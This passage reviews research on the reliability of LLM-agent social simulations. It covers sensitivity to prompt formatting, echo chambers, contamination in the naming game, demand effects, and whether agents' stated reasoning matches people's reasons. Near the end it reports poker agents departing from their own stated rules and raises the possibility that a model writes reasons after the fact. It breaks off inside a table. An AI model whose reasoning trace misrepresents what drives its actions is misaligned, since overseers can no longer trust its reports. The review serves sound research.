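Ye and colleagues use "butterfly effect" to mean a small change in individual behaviour that spreads through interaction and alters the collective result. They looked for one by comparing games between two copies of a model with games between a model and four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, and tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

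Replacing prose with bullets changed gpt-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the fixed strategies and by 75 points against a copy of itself. The effect also grew from 32 to 78 points in claude-haiku-4-5 and from 7 to 36 in gemini-2.5-flash, but it shrank from 10 to 1 in deepseek-v3.2. The growth may occur because one defection can provoke another in a game like this.

Interaction between agents can also hide the effect of a design change. Replacing prose with a table changed gpt-5.2's cooperation rate by 59 percentage points against the fixed strategies, but by only 1 percentage point against a copy of itself. The May paper reports that agents given the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents given prose when the opponent always cooperated. Defecting against that opponent earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so the agents given prose must have cooperated in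 almost every round and those given the table in almost none. Yet two agents given the table almost always cooperated with each other.

This comparison changes the description of the opponent as well as its behaviour. The prompt describes the opponent as following an unknown fixed policy in games against a fixed strategy, and as another model with the same kind of prompt in games between two agents. The second description alone might lead an agent to cooperate. Ye and colleagues could separate the effect of the description from that of the opponent's behaviour by using the same description in both cases.

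A result that depends on whether the instructions use bullet points is useless as evidence about human cooperation to researchers who use agents as stand-ins for people, but it is a finding for those who study AI agents themselves. Companies will write instructions for their agents in many different layouts, and an agent that switches from cooperating with others to exploiting them when the layout changes is hard to trust.

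### Who talks to whom in an echo chamber

Ye and colleagues also tested a larger and more open-ended simulation, in which a hundred agents discussed AI regulation for 15 rounds on a fixed social network. Each agent had a short biography and a fixed position on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. In each round, about 30% of the agents were active. They saw up to five recent posts from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent.

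The simulation therefore measures who interacts with whom, not whether opinions move apart. One measure is simply the share of reposts and replies between agents of the same opinion group. The other, assortativity, corrects that share for chance:

assortativity = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

If 54% of interactions stay within a group and chance would produce 40%, assortativity is 0.14 / 0.60, or 0.23. A value of 0 means that opinion doesn't affect whom agents choose.

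In the May paper, the network mattered most for gpt-5.2. Ye and colleagues rewired it so that like-minded agents were more often neighbours, a property called homophily, while each agent kept the same number of connections. Assortativity rose from 0.142 in the least homophilous network to 0.247 and then 0.287. When they gave supporters of regulation the most connections, 76% of interactions were within the same group, compared with 69% when opponents had the most.

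The October study covers more models and also tests a change in persona layout. The table gives the change in assortativity, with an asterisk marking statistically significant changes. The DeepSeek model here is v4-flash.

| Change | gpt-5.2 | claude-haiku-4-5 | gemini-2.5-flash | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in prose instead of bullets | −0.194* | −0.002 | −0.035* | −0.023 |
| 50% of agents active instead of 30% | +0.068* | +0.103* | +0.108* | +0.107* |
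| Memory of 4 rounds instead of 2 | −0.009 | +0.063* | +0.080* | +0.092* |
| Feed of 10 posts instead of 5 | +0.001 | +0.010 | +0.015* | +0.008 |

Rewriting the persona affected gpt-5.2 more than moving from the least to the most homophilous network, which changed assortativity by 0.145 in the May paper. The agents took the same type of action with either layout in 99.7% of cases, but often chose a different person to reply to or repost. A researcher who checked only how often agents post and reply would have missed the change.

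Some findings changed between the two papers. In the May paper, a longer feed raised gpt-5.2's assortativity by 0.030, and a higher activity rate had no significant effect. In the October paper, the higher activity rate had an effect but the longer feed did not. The October analysis corrects for multiple comparisons and the May analysis does not, but that cannot explain why the estimated effect of the feed fell from 0.030 to 0.001. Even 30 runs per condition may be too few to estimate effects of this size reliably.

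### When sensitivity is not a defect

A simulated echo chamber should depend on who follows whom, and agents that formed the same clusters however the network was wired would cast doubt on the simulation. Ye and colleagues therefore count a condition as relevant to a claim if human studies or social theory give it a meaningful role in the phenomenon. Homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, has such a role in echo chambers, so changes in the result as homophily varies show where the claim holds. If the result changes with the layout of a persona, which has no such role, that suggests the result comes from the software.

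To help researchers decide what to vary, they propose TRAILS, a Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations. It separates changes in representation from changes in design and contains 13 dimensions:

| Part of the simulation | What an audit can vary |
|---|---|
| Representation | Layout; order and placement of instructions; wording; presentation of the history; sequence of otherwise equivalent interactions |
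| Design: the agent | Model; content of the persona; beliefs and reasoning; memory |
| Design: the interaction | Rules for who acts and how; interventions such as moderation |
| Design: the population | Network and feed; size and make-up of the population |

An accompanying "audit card" applies the taxonomy to a particular claim. Researchers first state the claim and what would count as preserving it, such as an effect keeping its direction. They then decide which changes are relevant to the claim, and register the versions to test and the tolerated differences before seeing the results. Finally they report all the effects and choose one of four verdicts:

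| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Robust | The claim holds under every change tested, and the tests are broad and precise enough |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds under only some of the relevant conditions |
| Implementation-sensitive | An irrelevant choice substantially changes the conclusion |
| Inconclusive | The tests are too few or too imprecise to decide |

Ye and colleagues classified the claim that gpt-5.2 agents cooperate stably as implementation-sensitive, because the cooperation collapsed under bullet-point formatting. In May they classified the claim that echo chambers form as scope-limited, because same-group interactions made up 46% of the total in the least homophilous network and 54% in the other two. In October they called it inconclusive, because they had not set a criterion for what counts as an echo chamber.

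The later verdict is more convincing. A threshold of 50% makes sense for two groups of equal size, but this simulation has three opinion groups, so chance alone would usually produce a lower share. Even in the least homophilous network, assortativity was 0.142, which shows that agents favoured their own group.

The card also depends heavily on which conditions researchers judge relevant to a claim. Ye and colleagues treat activity rate and feed length as irrelevant to theirs, but real platforms differ in both, and a study of feed design would have to treat feed length as relevant. Reclassifying a condition can change a claim from implementation-sensitive to scope-limited, which sounds much better, so there is good reason to justify and register the classification in advance, as the card requires.

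### Changing seven choices at once

An audit that changes one choice at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of choices. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) instead ran 595 simulations of a social network with randomly drawn settings. They varied the model, the number of agents (from 64 to 4,096), the type of network, its homophily, the mix of user types, whether agents saw their own survey answers, and whether a biased news account was present. The four models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on social media data. The researchers surveyed the agents on a divisive question every 250 steps.

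They then calculated how much of the variation between runs each choice explained by itself:

| Outcome | Strongest influence | Next strongest |
|---|---|---|
| How often agents changed their opinion | Number of agents, 23% | Model, 20% |
| Change in consensus | Model, 9% | Seeing own survey answers, 3% |
| How easily a classifier recognised the text as AI-written | Model, 27% | Seeing own survey answers, 26% |
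| Change in assortativity | Homophily, 9% | Number of agents, 4% |

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues conclude that the model is the most important choice. They suspect that the number of agents influenced opinion changes because of how they surveyed the agents. But the model explained only 9% of the variation in consensus, so knowing which model was used would not help much in predicting a single run. The model's lead in the classifier test is also too small to matter.

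The biased news account had no measurable effect on opinions, even though the team gave it the best-connected position in the network. This is weak evidence about real news media, because one account's posts may have been too small a share of what agents saw.

The effects of some design choices depended on others. Consensus among Qwen agents fell by 0.107 on average when they could not see their earlier survey answers, but by only 0.004 when they could. For Minitaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, it fell by 0.095 either way. Seeing the answers also made agents who changed their opinion more likely to join the majority, by 7.5 percentage points with 1,024 agents and 6.4 with 4,096. The effect was not significant with 64 or 256 agents.

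The study has no human data on opinion change, so it can't show which settings are more realistic. Its only measure of realism is the classifier, which is based on writing style. Adding survey answers made the text easier to recognise because agents kept returning to the survey topic, so questioning agents during a run may change what they write afterwards.

### Is an audit worth the trouble?

One objection to robustness audits is that every scientific method is sensitive to something. Older agent-based models depend on their starting conditions, and human experiments depend on sampling and question wording. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have developed procedures to handle this sensitivity. Social scientists, for example, run "multiverse" analyses, repeating an analysis under many defensible choices and reporting all the results.

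The reply is persuasive, especially given the size of the effects. Some sensitivity to wording may be human-like, so Ye and colleagues treat the game's description as a relevant condition. But it is much harder to believe that people would go from almost always cooperating to mostly defecting because their instructions came in bullet points.

Computing time is a more serious objection. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' seven choices allow 1,024 combinations, and each run took at least two hours on a high-end processor. Running every combination thirty times would take one such processor at least seven years. Choosing settings at random reduced the number of runs from 30,720 to 595, but provided little information about any particular combination.

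Ye and colleagues answer that the amount of auditing should depend on how a simulation is used. One that only suggests hypotheses needs a few checks, while one that guides policy needs many, and researchers can start with the design choices most likely to undermine their conclusion. This is sensible, but starting there assumes that researchers can guess which choices those are, and Ye and colleagues themselves say that nobody can tell without an audit.

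Small games need so few model calls that expense is a poor reason to skip these checks. The test of three persona layouts takes 3 × 30 × 10 × 2, or 1,800, decisions per model, compared with 100,000 calls in Larooij and Törnberg's example of a single run with 100 agents. For large simulations, auditing a smaller version may not be enough. In Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' results, an audit with 256 agents would have missed an effect that appeared with 1,024.

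## Are the results produced by interaction, or recalled from training data?

A finding can hold under every change of layout and still come from the model's training data rather than the agents' interaction. Researchers call this contamination, or data leakage. The most detailed dispute about it concerns the naming game, in which two agents at a time earn points for choosing the same name.

### Conventions without a coordinator

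Ashery and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2025) ran the game with populations of identical agents. All the agents in a population used the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and none had a persona. The code shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every encounter, so agents could not agree by picking the first one. Populations of 24 still settled on a single letter with all four models, and so did Llama-3 populations of up to 200.

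When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on A, which individual agents already preferred before their first encounter. In other cases, agents had no preference at the start, but their populations still came to favor one letter. In one test, Llama-3.1 agents chose between Q and M. With an empty memory, they picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By their third encounter they picked M 56.3% of the time, and all 40 simulated populations ended up using M. Ashery and colleagues call this "collective bias".

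They traced the preference for M to the way agents respond to their memories. After one encounter, agents kept the name they had used 99.4% of the time if it had matched, and switched 97.3% of the time if it hadn't. After two mismatches, agents favored M. Those that had tried M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. As more agents choose M, others are more likely to match on it, so the preference grows.

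This weakens the claim that the agents are individually unbiased. The percentages come from single agents with a given history, so the preference for M is already in the model and appears when the agent has the right memories. A safety tester who checked only an agent's first choice would miss it. The effect also varies between models. Claude populations settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

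Ashery and colleagues then tested how many dissenters it takes to overturn a convention. They filled every agent's memory with one name and had a committed minority always use the other. In the table, the stronger name is M and the weaker one is Q.

| Model | Agents | Needed to overturn the stronger name | Needed to overturn the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
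| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means Llama-3.1 populations abandoned Q for M without any committed agents. The threshold was 25% in a comparable human experiment and is between 10% and 40% in theoretical models. Only Claude came close to the human figure, and five of the eight values lie outside the theoretical range.

### The objection

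Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. (Törnberg also co-wrote the review of how 35 simulations were validated.) They first object to a step taken from the classic naming game, in which the code cuts an agent's inventory of names down to the one that has just matched. They argue that this makes further matches on that name trivial.

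Their second objection is more serious. The models' training data probably includes research on coordination games, so an agent that recognises the game may reproduce the usual outcome. An observer could not distinguish this from agents forming a convention through interaction.

Barrie and Törnberg tested whether 14 models recognise the game by showing each one the rules ten times. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had matched. Many also predicted convergence on a single choice, though less reliably. The question about convergence is somewhat leading, since it assumes that the game converges.

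Disguising the game may not stop a model from recognising it. Ashery and colleagues had already repeated the game with random six-character strings as names and with reworded prompts, and biased conventions still formed. But Barrie and Törnberg point out that a model can recognise the general structure whatever the names are. They would be more convinced by a game that no model has seen before, although researchers would have to invent one that is also relevant to human behaviour. They see some promise in examining a model's internal activity or measuring how predictable a prompt is to the model, but consider it an open question whether either method would work for simulated societies.

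### The reply

The original team, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), replied the following month in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They defend the inventory step as a standard part of the game and add that agreement within pairs can obstruct agreement across the population, because different pairs may settle on different names. The objection to the inventory step also seems weak because, according to the original study, the prompt lists all the names at every encounter, so the model can still choose any of them.

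On leakage, they argue that the models treat the game as one against a single player, even though they are in a population. They asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or many, and every answer was one player. The models questioned by Barrie and Törnberg therefore probably predicted convergence within a pair. If agents followed the models' advice and kept the first name that matched, separate pairs would keep different names and no common convention would form.

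Flint Ashery and colleagues also cite the committed minorities as evidence against recall. An agent acting out a known script, in which groups converge and then stay put, would not give way to dissenters. Llama-3.1's unprompted switch from Q to M fits such a script even less well, because the usual advice is to keep a name that works.

Their most general point is that a model may recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally. They admit that this is hard to test conclusively and that leakage may rule out some experiments. In informal tests in early 2024, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game.

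### What each side establishes

Barrie and Törnberg show that models recognise a coordination game, but they do not show that this recognition causes the conventions. The reply makes it unlikely that agents are just reproducing an outcome they already know. Agents cannot learn from research on the game whether to settle on Q or M, so they can agree only by reacting to one another.

The agents might still have learned from training data how to react to each other. After one encounter, the Llama-3.1 agents came close to following a simple rule of keeping a name that matched and switching to the partner's name after a mismatch. A model could easily have learned this rule from textbooks. The rule would also make ordinary agents give way to a committed minority, because only the ordinary agents would ever switch. The minority experiments are therefore weaker evidence against leakage than the reply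 suggests.

But this rule cannot produce a convention on its own. With two names, if both partners switch after every mismatch, they swap names, and the number of agents using each name never changes. The populations must have agreed because agents departed from the rule, and Llama-3.1 agents did so mostly in favour of M. That preference probably comes from training too, but it isn't a memory of the experiment. Bin Tareaf's later tests with shuffled name lists and altered payoffs support a similar distinction. Agents negotiated towards a name they already favoured, but showed clearer signs of recall in some bargaining games.

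If a simulation's agents stand in for people, a rule learned from textbooks is a serious problem, because the simulation may reproduce what social scientists already believe. The rule's origin matters much less for Ashery and colleagues, because they study AI agents themselves, and agents used in practice will have the same training.

### Six principles for simulated societies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) extends the concern from one game to hundreds of simulations. It draws on research into demand effects, which occur when participants guess what an experimenter expects and change their behaviour to fit. The psychologist Martin Orne reported in 1959 that an effect appeared only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. LLM agents could show demand effects because the prompt specifies how they should behave or because the model recognises the experiment.

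PIMMUR stands for six principles. The last column gives the share of studies that met each one, excluding studies that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to what other agents do, not to figures that the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
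| Memory | Agents keep and update an internal state over time | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt describes the situation and possible actions without pushing agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents do not know the hypothesis, design or scoring | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers who claim a resemblance to people compare the results with human data, not only with a theoretical model | 36.1% |

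The researchers derived the principles from a pilot review of 39 papers, then registered a plan for a larger audit. The September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The researchers used language models to help screen the papers and extract details. Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six principles, while 91.1% failed at least one. The rest did not report enough to be judged on all six.

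Passing all six is difficult, so the low total is less informative than the share of simulations that passes each one. Most simulations have varied agents that interact and remember. The failures are mostly in what researchers tell the agents, what the models can guess, and what the results are compared with.

### How the auditors tested prompts

To test whether models were unaware of a study's goal, the auditors gave each study's prompt to six models released in 2026, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They then told each model to forget the task, infer the user's intention and name the social phenomenon under study. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. A study failed this test if at least half of the models recognised its goal.

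None of the bargaining studies passed, and only 10.5% of those on public goods did, compared with 70.6% of those on group deliberation. In the pilot review, older models such as GPT-4o recognised 50.8% of experiments. The auditors conclude that more capable models make the problem worse. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of studies, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

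To test minimal control, the auditors gave a model the prompt and the result the researchers hoped to see, and asked it to look for steering. An instruction to show a particular bias counted as steering, but a personality, a factual record of what others had done, or a required answer format did not. By this test, 50.6% of prompts steered the agents. Models make mistakes at this task. In an earlier version of the audit, they often classified personality traits as excessive control when human experts did not.

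### Five experiments, run again

The auditors also reran five published experiments with designs they considered more faithful to the principles. The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, except where the table mentions the September revision.

| Experiment | Original claim and design | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Agents show confirmation bias as a false story spreads; the prompt told them to show it | Removed that instruction | Believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
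| Social balance | Groups of three settle into stable patterns of friends and enemies; the prompt stated who liked whom | Gave agents personalities and had them infer relationships from conversation | Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Telephone game | A message becomes distorted as agents pass it on; the prompt asked for the greatest possible accuracy | Removed the request for accuracy | The message lost its original meaning faster |
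| Herd effect | Agents abandon their own answer to follow others; the prompt listed the others' answers | Replaced the list with a five-round discussion | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Network growth | New agents befriend those who already have many friends; the prompt gave the numbers | Hid the numbers and had agents form impressions in conversation | At first a closer match to real networks; in the September revision, no difference between the designs |

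The fake-news experiment gives the clearest result because the auditors could isolate a single instruction, which told agents to show confirmation bias. Thirty agents discussed a story for 20 rounds, and two believed it at the start. Without the instruction, many asked for independent verification. The difference between prompts with and without the instruction remained when the auditors changed five other words in each prompt. The original result therefore depended heavily on telling agents to show the bias under study.

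In the telephone game, the auditors also removed a single instruction, the request for accuracy, and distortion increased rather than disappearing. Whether the request is a flaw depends on the human situation the chain represents, since a person relaying an urgent warning would also try to be accurate.

The other three reruns are harder to interpret because the auditors changed several things at once. In the social balance experiment, a group of three is balanced if all are friends, two friends share an enemy, or all are enemies. Agents in the original design often cited the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance in their reasoning, which is good evidence that they recognised the experiment. When the auditors introduced their changes separately, conversation alone made almost no difference, varied personalities reduced balance by 14%, and the change meant to keep agents from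 recognising the experiment reduced it by 26%.

But that last change also removed the statement of who liked whom. An agent that doesn't know two of its friends are enemies has no reason to act. The fall in balanced groups may therefore come from missing information as well as from missing clues to the hypothesis. The new design also changed the measurement, using software to classify the tone of agents' descriptions instead of having agents give a positive or negative verdict.

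The herd experiment has a similar problem. A list of eight answers shows exactly how large the majority is, but a discussion may leave it unclear. If agents change their answers less often in a discussion, it might be because they no longer recognise the experiment or because the majority has less influence. Researchers who study conformity in humans also normally show participants what others have chosen, so the list is not obviously less realistic than a discussion.

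Such reruns also need checking, as the network growth experiment shows. The earlier version reported that the redesigned simulation of 300 agents fitted the pattern of real social networks better, with an R² (the share of variation that the fitted line explains) of 0.93 instead of 0.56. A later finding showed no difference, so this experiment no longer supports the claim that better design changes the result.

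### Can agents be kept unaware?

The unawareness test measures whether a model can identify an experiment when told to look for one. It does not show that agents think about the experiment during a run, or that recognising it changes their behaviour. Heider's name in an agent's reasoning is stronger evidence that agents think about the experiment during a run. To test whether this changes their behaviour, researchers could give two groups of agents the same rules and information, tell only one group the hypothesis, and compare what they do. If the groups behaved alike, knowing the hypothesis would not have mattered much.

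Hiding an experiment from LLM agents can also conflict with describing it accurately to them. People who play a public goods game in a laboratory learn exactly how the pool pays out. An LLM agent needs the same information, but the payoffs make the game recognisable. A researcher who conceals them to pass the unawareness test is no longer running the same game. People can recognise experiments too, and Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in coordination games. It may be fairer to compare LLM agents with people who have similar knowledge than with an ideal participant who has none.

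The other principles also depend on the research question. The auditors accept that a selfish persona counts as steering in a general study of public goods but not in a study of how selfish people behave. The naming-game study would fail the profile principle because its agents are identical, but using identical agents rules out personality differences as an explanation for the conventions. *The PIMMUR Principles* applies the six principles when researchers claim that a simulated society reproduces or predicts human behaviour. It does not treat them as a universal checklist, and it defends simple simulations that isolate a mechanism.

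A study can meet all six of the audit's rules and still be wrong about people. The rule for realism only requires researchers to compare their results with human data, so a study can pass even if its results differ from those data.

Control over the training data would allow a more direct test of leakage. Barrie and Törnberg consider the problem intractable without such control, but some models are now trained only on old texts. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites one called talkie, a 13-billion-parameter "vintage" model with a knowledge cutoff around 1930. Heider published his theory in 1946 and Steels introduced his naming game in 1995, so neither could be in its training data. If agents using such a model could follow the rules and formed conventions, they could not be recalling the published experiments. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model of that size might just be bad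 at the game.

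## Should the agents' reasoning be measured as well as their actions?

The dispute over the naming game shows that the same behaviour can have different causes. Two agents that act alike may therefore act differently when conditions change.

Suppose a city plans to allow taller apartment buildings in a neighbourhood, a policy known as upzoning. Two residents, Ana and Ben, rate their support at 3 out of 10. Ana rents a flat and expects luxury buildings to push up rents. Ben owns a house and fears that cheap flats will bring crime. If the agents simulating them also answer 3, they match the residents' ratings perfectly, even if both agents have Ana's reason. Then the buildings go up and rents fall by 10–15%. Ana and both agents now support the policy, but Ben is as worried as before, so his agent no longer matches him.

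Ben's opinions come from a sample interview that Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) published with *HugAgent*, a benchmark of how well models predict a particular person's beliefs. The interviewee expected upzoning to lower rents but opposed it because they feared crime.

### Beliefs as a graph of causes

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* that agents should reproduce how people reach their opinions. Their position paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, criticises simulations that give agents demographic details and check only how they behave.

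GenMinds is a proposed alternative design. A language model first interviews a person and asks, for example, why they support a policy and what it would affect. The model then converts the answers into a graph. Each node is a concept, such as rents or crime, and each arrow records the person's belief that one thing raises or lowers another, with a degree of confidence.

In Ana's graph, taller buildings would lead to higher rents, which would reduce support. In Ben's, taller buildings would bring poorer newcomers, who would bring crime, which would reduce support. Ben's graph would also have an arrow from taller buildings to lower rents, but none from rents to support. To simulate a fall in rents, the code sets the "rents" node to "low", ignores the arrows leading into it, and passes the change along the arrows leading out. Ana's support rises and Ben's doesn't change.

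Li, Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with a real interview about surveillance cameras. When they set "transparency" to "high" in the resulting graph, the probability of concern about privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability of opposition to surveillance falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The paper does not compare these changes with how the interviewee would react.

They use the term "reasoning fidelity" for how well an agent forms and revises beliefs in the way people do. It has three parts:

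| Property | What a test would check | In the housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Whether a researcher can follow the steps that led to an opinion | Ben's opposition leads back through crime to newcomers |
| Counterfactual adaptability | Whether the opinion changes sensibly when a condition changes | Lower rents win over Ana but not Ben |
| Motif compositionality | Whether the agent reuses a piece of reasoning on other topics | Ben's fear of crime also makes him favour security cameras |

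RECAP is their proposed benchmark for these properties. It would use interviews in which annotators have marked the causal links, and give models tasks such as reconstructing a person's belief graph. Its metrics cover how similar the human and model graphs are, how coherent the model's reasoning is, and whether its beliefs change sensibly. None of them measures whether the model reuses reasoning across topics, although that is one of the three properties. Li, Wu and colleagues did not build a GenMinds agent to compare with an ordinary one, and they did not score any model on RECAP, so their claim that belief graphs would improve simulations remains untested.

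The graphs may also make people's beliefs look tidier than they are. GenMinds does not allow loops, so it could not represent the beliefs of someone who thinks that crime drives out shops and that empty shops attract crime.

### What a test with 54 people found

*HugAgent*, by largely the same group, does report results, but for ordinary language models instead of GenMinds agents. Li, Mo and colleagues surveyed and interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance and zoning, and kept 54 of more than 120 participants after quality checks. Models then made two kinds of prediction about each person.

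The first concerned existing beliefs, such as whether the person thinks more reliable technology would raise or lower support for cameras. The second concerned changes. Participants had re-rated their support for a policy under an imagined condition, such as a fall in rents, and rated how much various reasons mattered to them. A prediction counted as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. Random guesses were right 52% of the time for beliefs and 43% for changes.

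The table shows the results for GPT-4o, with a human comparison in the last row.

| Information about the person | Existing beliefs | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Someone else's answers on the same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| The person's answers on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| The person's answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The person's own retest after two weeks | 84.8% | 85.7% |

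The best systems came within about 7 points of the retest on existing beliefs but were 17 points below it on changes. The retest figures come from only 13 people. The newest models tested included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

Models often failed to predict that someone would change their mind. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right 49% of the time about whether an opinion would change, compared with 80% in the human retest. It was right about the direction of a change 89% of the time. In the housing example, an agent with this weakness might describe Ana's worry about rents correctly and still oppose the buildings after rents had fallen. Longer interviews tended to help models predict existing beliefs but made almost no difference to predictions of change.

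Answers on another topic predicted existing beliefs barely better than demographics did. Li, Mo and colleagues conclude that models match related statements within a topic and do not grasp how a person reasons. But an interview about healthcare may contain little information about someone's views on zoning. The retest doesn't rule this out, because repeating an answer is easier than predicting one from another topic. A fairer comparison would have human readers make the same predictions from the same interviews.

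### People who almost acted

Reasons are hardest to infer from behaviour when someone decides not to act. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) describes two teenagers who post nothing on social media. One writes about having a bad day, worries that two friends will share screenshots, and deletes the draft. The other never thinks of posting. Their posting records are identical, but a smaller audience might help only the first.

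A simulation can match people's behaviour perfectly and still mislead a designer. Suppose 100 real teenagers post nothing, 60 out of fear and 40 out of lack of interest. A simulation also has 100 silent agents, but only 10 are afraid. If a new privacy setting removed the fear and everyone who had been afraid then posted, 60 teenagers would post but only 10 agents would.

Kim and Boggust propose that researchers record a "scenario–reasoning–action triple" for each decision. For example, the scenario might be a platform where classmates and a few adults can see a teenager's posts, the reasoning might be that friends may share a post and others may judge it, and the action might be deleting the draft. A simulation has "representational adequacy" if its agents' reasoning traces match what people in the population it simulates would say in the same situation.

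Whether the agents' reasoning is adequate depends on the claim the simulation is meant to support. A simulation might represent teenagers' fear of an audience well enough to study why they hold back, but be useless for studying addiction to the platform. The reasons must also belong to the right people, so a simulation with 60 frightened agents is still misleading if it assigns the fear to the wrong groups of teenagers.

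This standard is less demanding than reasoning fidelity in one respect, because an agent can meet it without a belief graph. Kim and Boggust ran no study and leave open how to measure adequacy, but they suggest drawing on participants' own accounts, experts and existing research.

### Simulated reasons for buying sunscreen

In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) ran a small test of whether simulated reasons match human ones. They showed three sunscreen concepts to 94 women in India, who rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each one and explained why. Language models coded each explanation for seven kinds of reason, such as price and trust in the evidence. Each reason scored +1 if it favoured buying, −1 if it discouraged it and 0 if it played no part.

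The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the ratings. Its average error was 0.86 points when it used information about the respondent and the product. Adding the respondent's reasons cut the error to 0.63.

They then had a language model predict the reasons without seeing the explanation or rating. On 30 difficult cases, they compared these predicted reasons with several alternatives:

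| Reasons supplied to the statistical model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The respondent's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Reasons shuffled between cases | 1.85 |
| Predicted by a language model | 2.28 |

The predicted reasons were worse than none. Respondents had given only 21% of the reasons the language model listed. The model often repeated the product's selling points. For example, one respondent doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulated explanation might list those ingredients as an advantage.

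The sample is small, and respondents explained their ratings after giving them. Someone who has just given a product a 1 will naturally write something negative, so the fact that the human reasons predict the ratings doesn't prove that they caused them. The failure of the simulated reasons is still informative, because an agent's fluent explanation could lead a company to fix the wrong feature.

### When agents depart from their own reasoning

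An agent's reasoning trace may also be a poor guide to its actions. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with agents playing Texas Hold'em poker, where software can calculate a reference move for each decision. Wang checked separately whether the agents' decisions followed from their stated reasoning and whether they then did what they had decided.

Agents nearly always did what they had decided to do. When Wang had them state the decision on a separate labelled line, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When code instead searched ordinary text for phrases such as "should raise", the rates were 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. Most of this apparent inconsistency was measurement error, because agents often mention several moves before choosing one and the code picked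 out the wrong one.

To check the reasoning itself, Wang had agents estimate their equity, roughly the chance of winning the hand, and compare it with the pot odds:

pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

An agent that must pay 10 chips to stay in a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. The prompt told agents to fold if their equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one decision, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It should have raised under the rule it had just repeated, but it called because of the hand's "marginal strength".

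Haiku's decisions agreed with the reference move 62% of the time. Of the 653 disagreements Wang could analyse, Haiku had misjudged its equity in 38% and misapplied its own rule in 33%, and the other 29% were close calls. Misapplications made up 11% of all Haiku's decisions with complete answers, compared with 3% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, whose figure is less certain because it gave complete answers much less often.

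When Haiku misapplied its rule, it played more cautiously than the rule required 99.5% of the time. Wang takes this as evidence of hedging, because poor arithmetic should produce errors in both directions. The figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the rule calls for a raise, any other move is more cautious. A follow-up experiment supports hedging more strongly, because telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and omit qualitative caveats cut misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

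If something similar happens in simulated societies, an agent could describe a bold character accurately and still act cautiously. Wang suggests this possibility but did not test it.

### Faithful to the model or similar to people?

These poker results concern consistency, which is easier to establish than faithfulness. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the action. A model could choose a move first and then write reasons to fit, and its decision and action would still agree. Haiku's remark about marginal strength, by contrast, broke its rule but may have truthfully described why it called.

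Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by changing the trace. Wang cites work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut traces short, reworded them or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. Kim and Boggust suggest adapting this to simulations. For example, a researcher could remove the worry about screenshots from an agent's trace and check whether the agent still deletes the draft. If it does, the worry probably did not determine the action.

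Researchers must also consider whether asking for a reasoning trace changes the behaviour they want to explain, as step-by-step instructions did for one model in Bin Tareaf's benchmark.

A faithful trace need not resemble human reasoning, and a human-like trace need not be faithful. An agent that plays Ben could fall into any of four categories:

| | The stated reason drives the agent's answer | Something else drives the agent's answer |
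|---|---|---|
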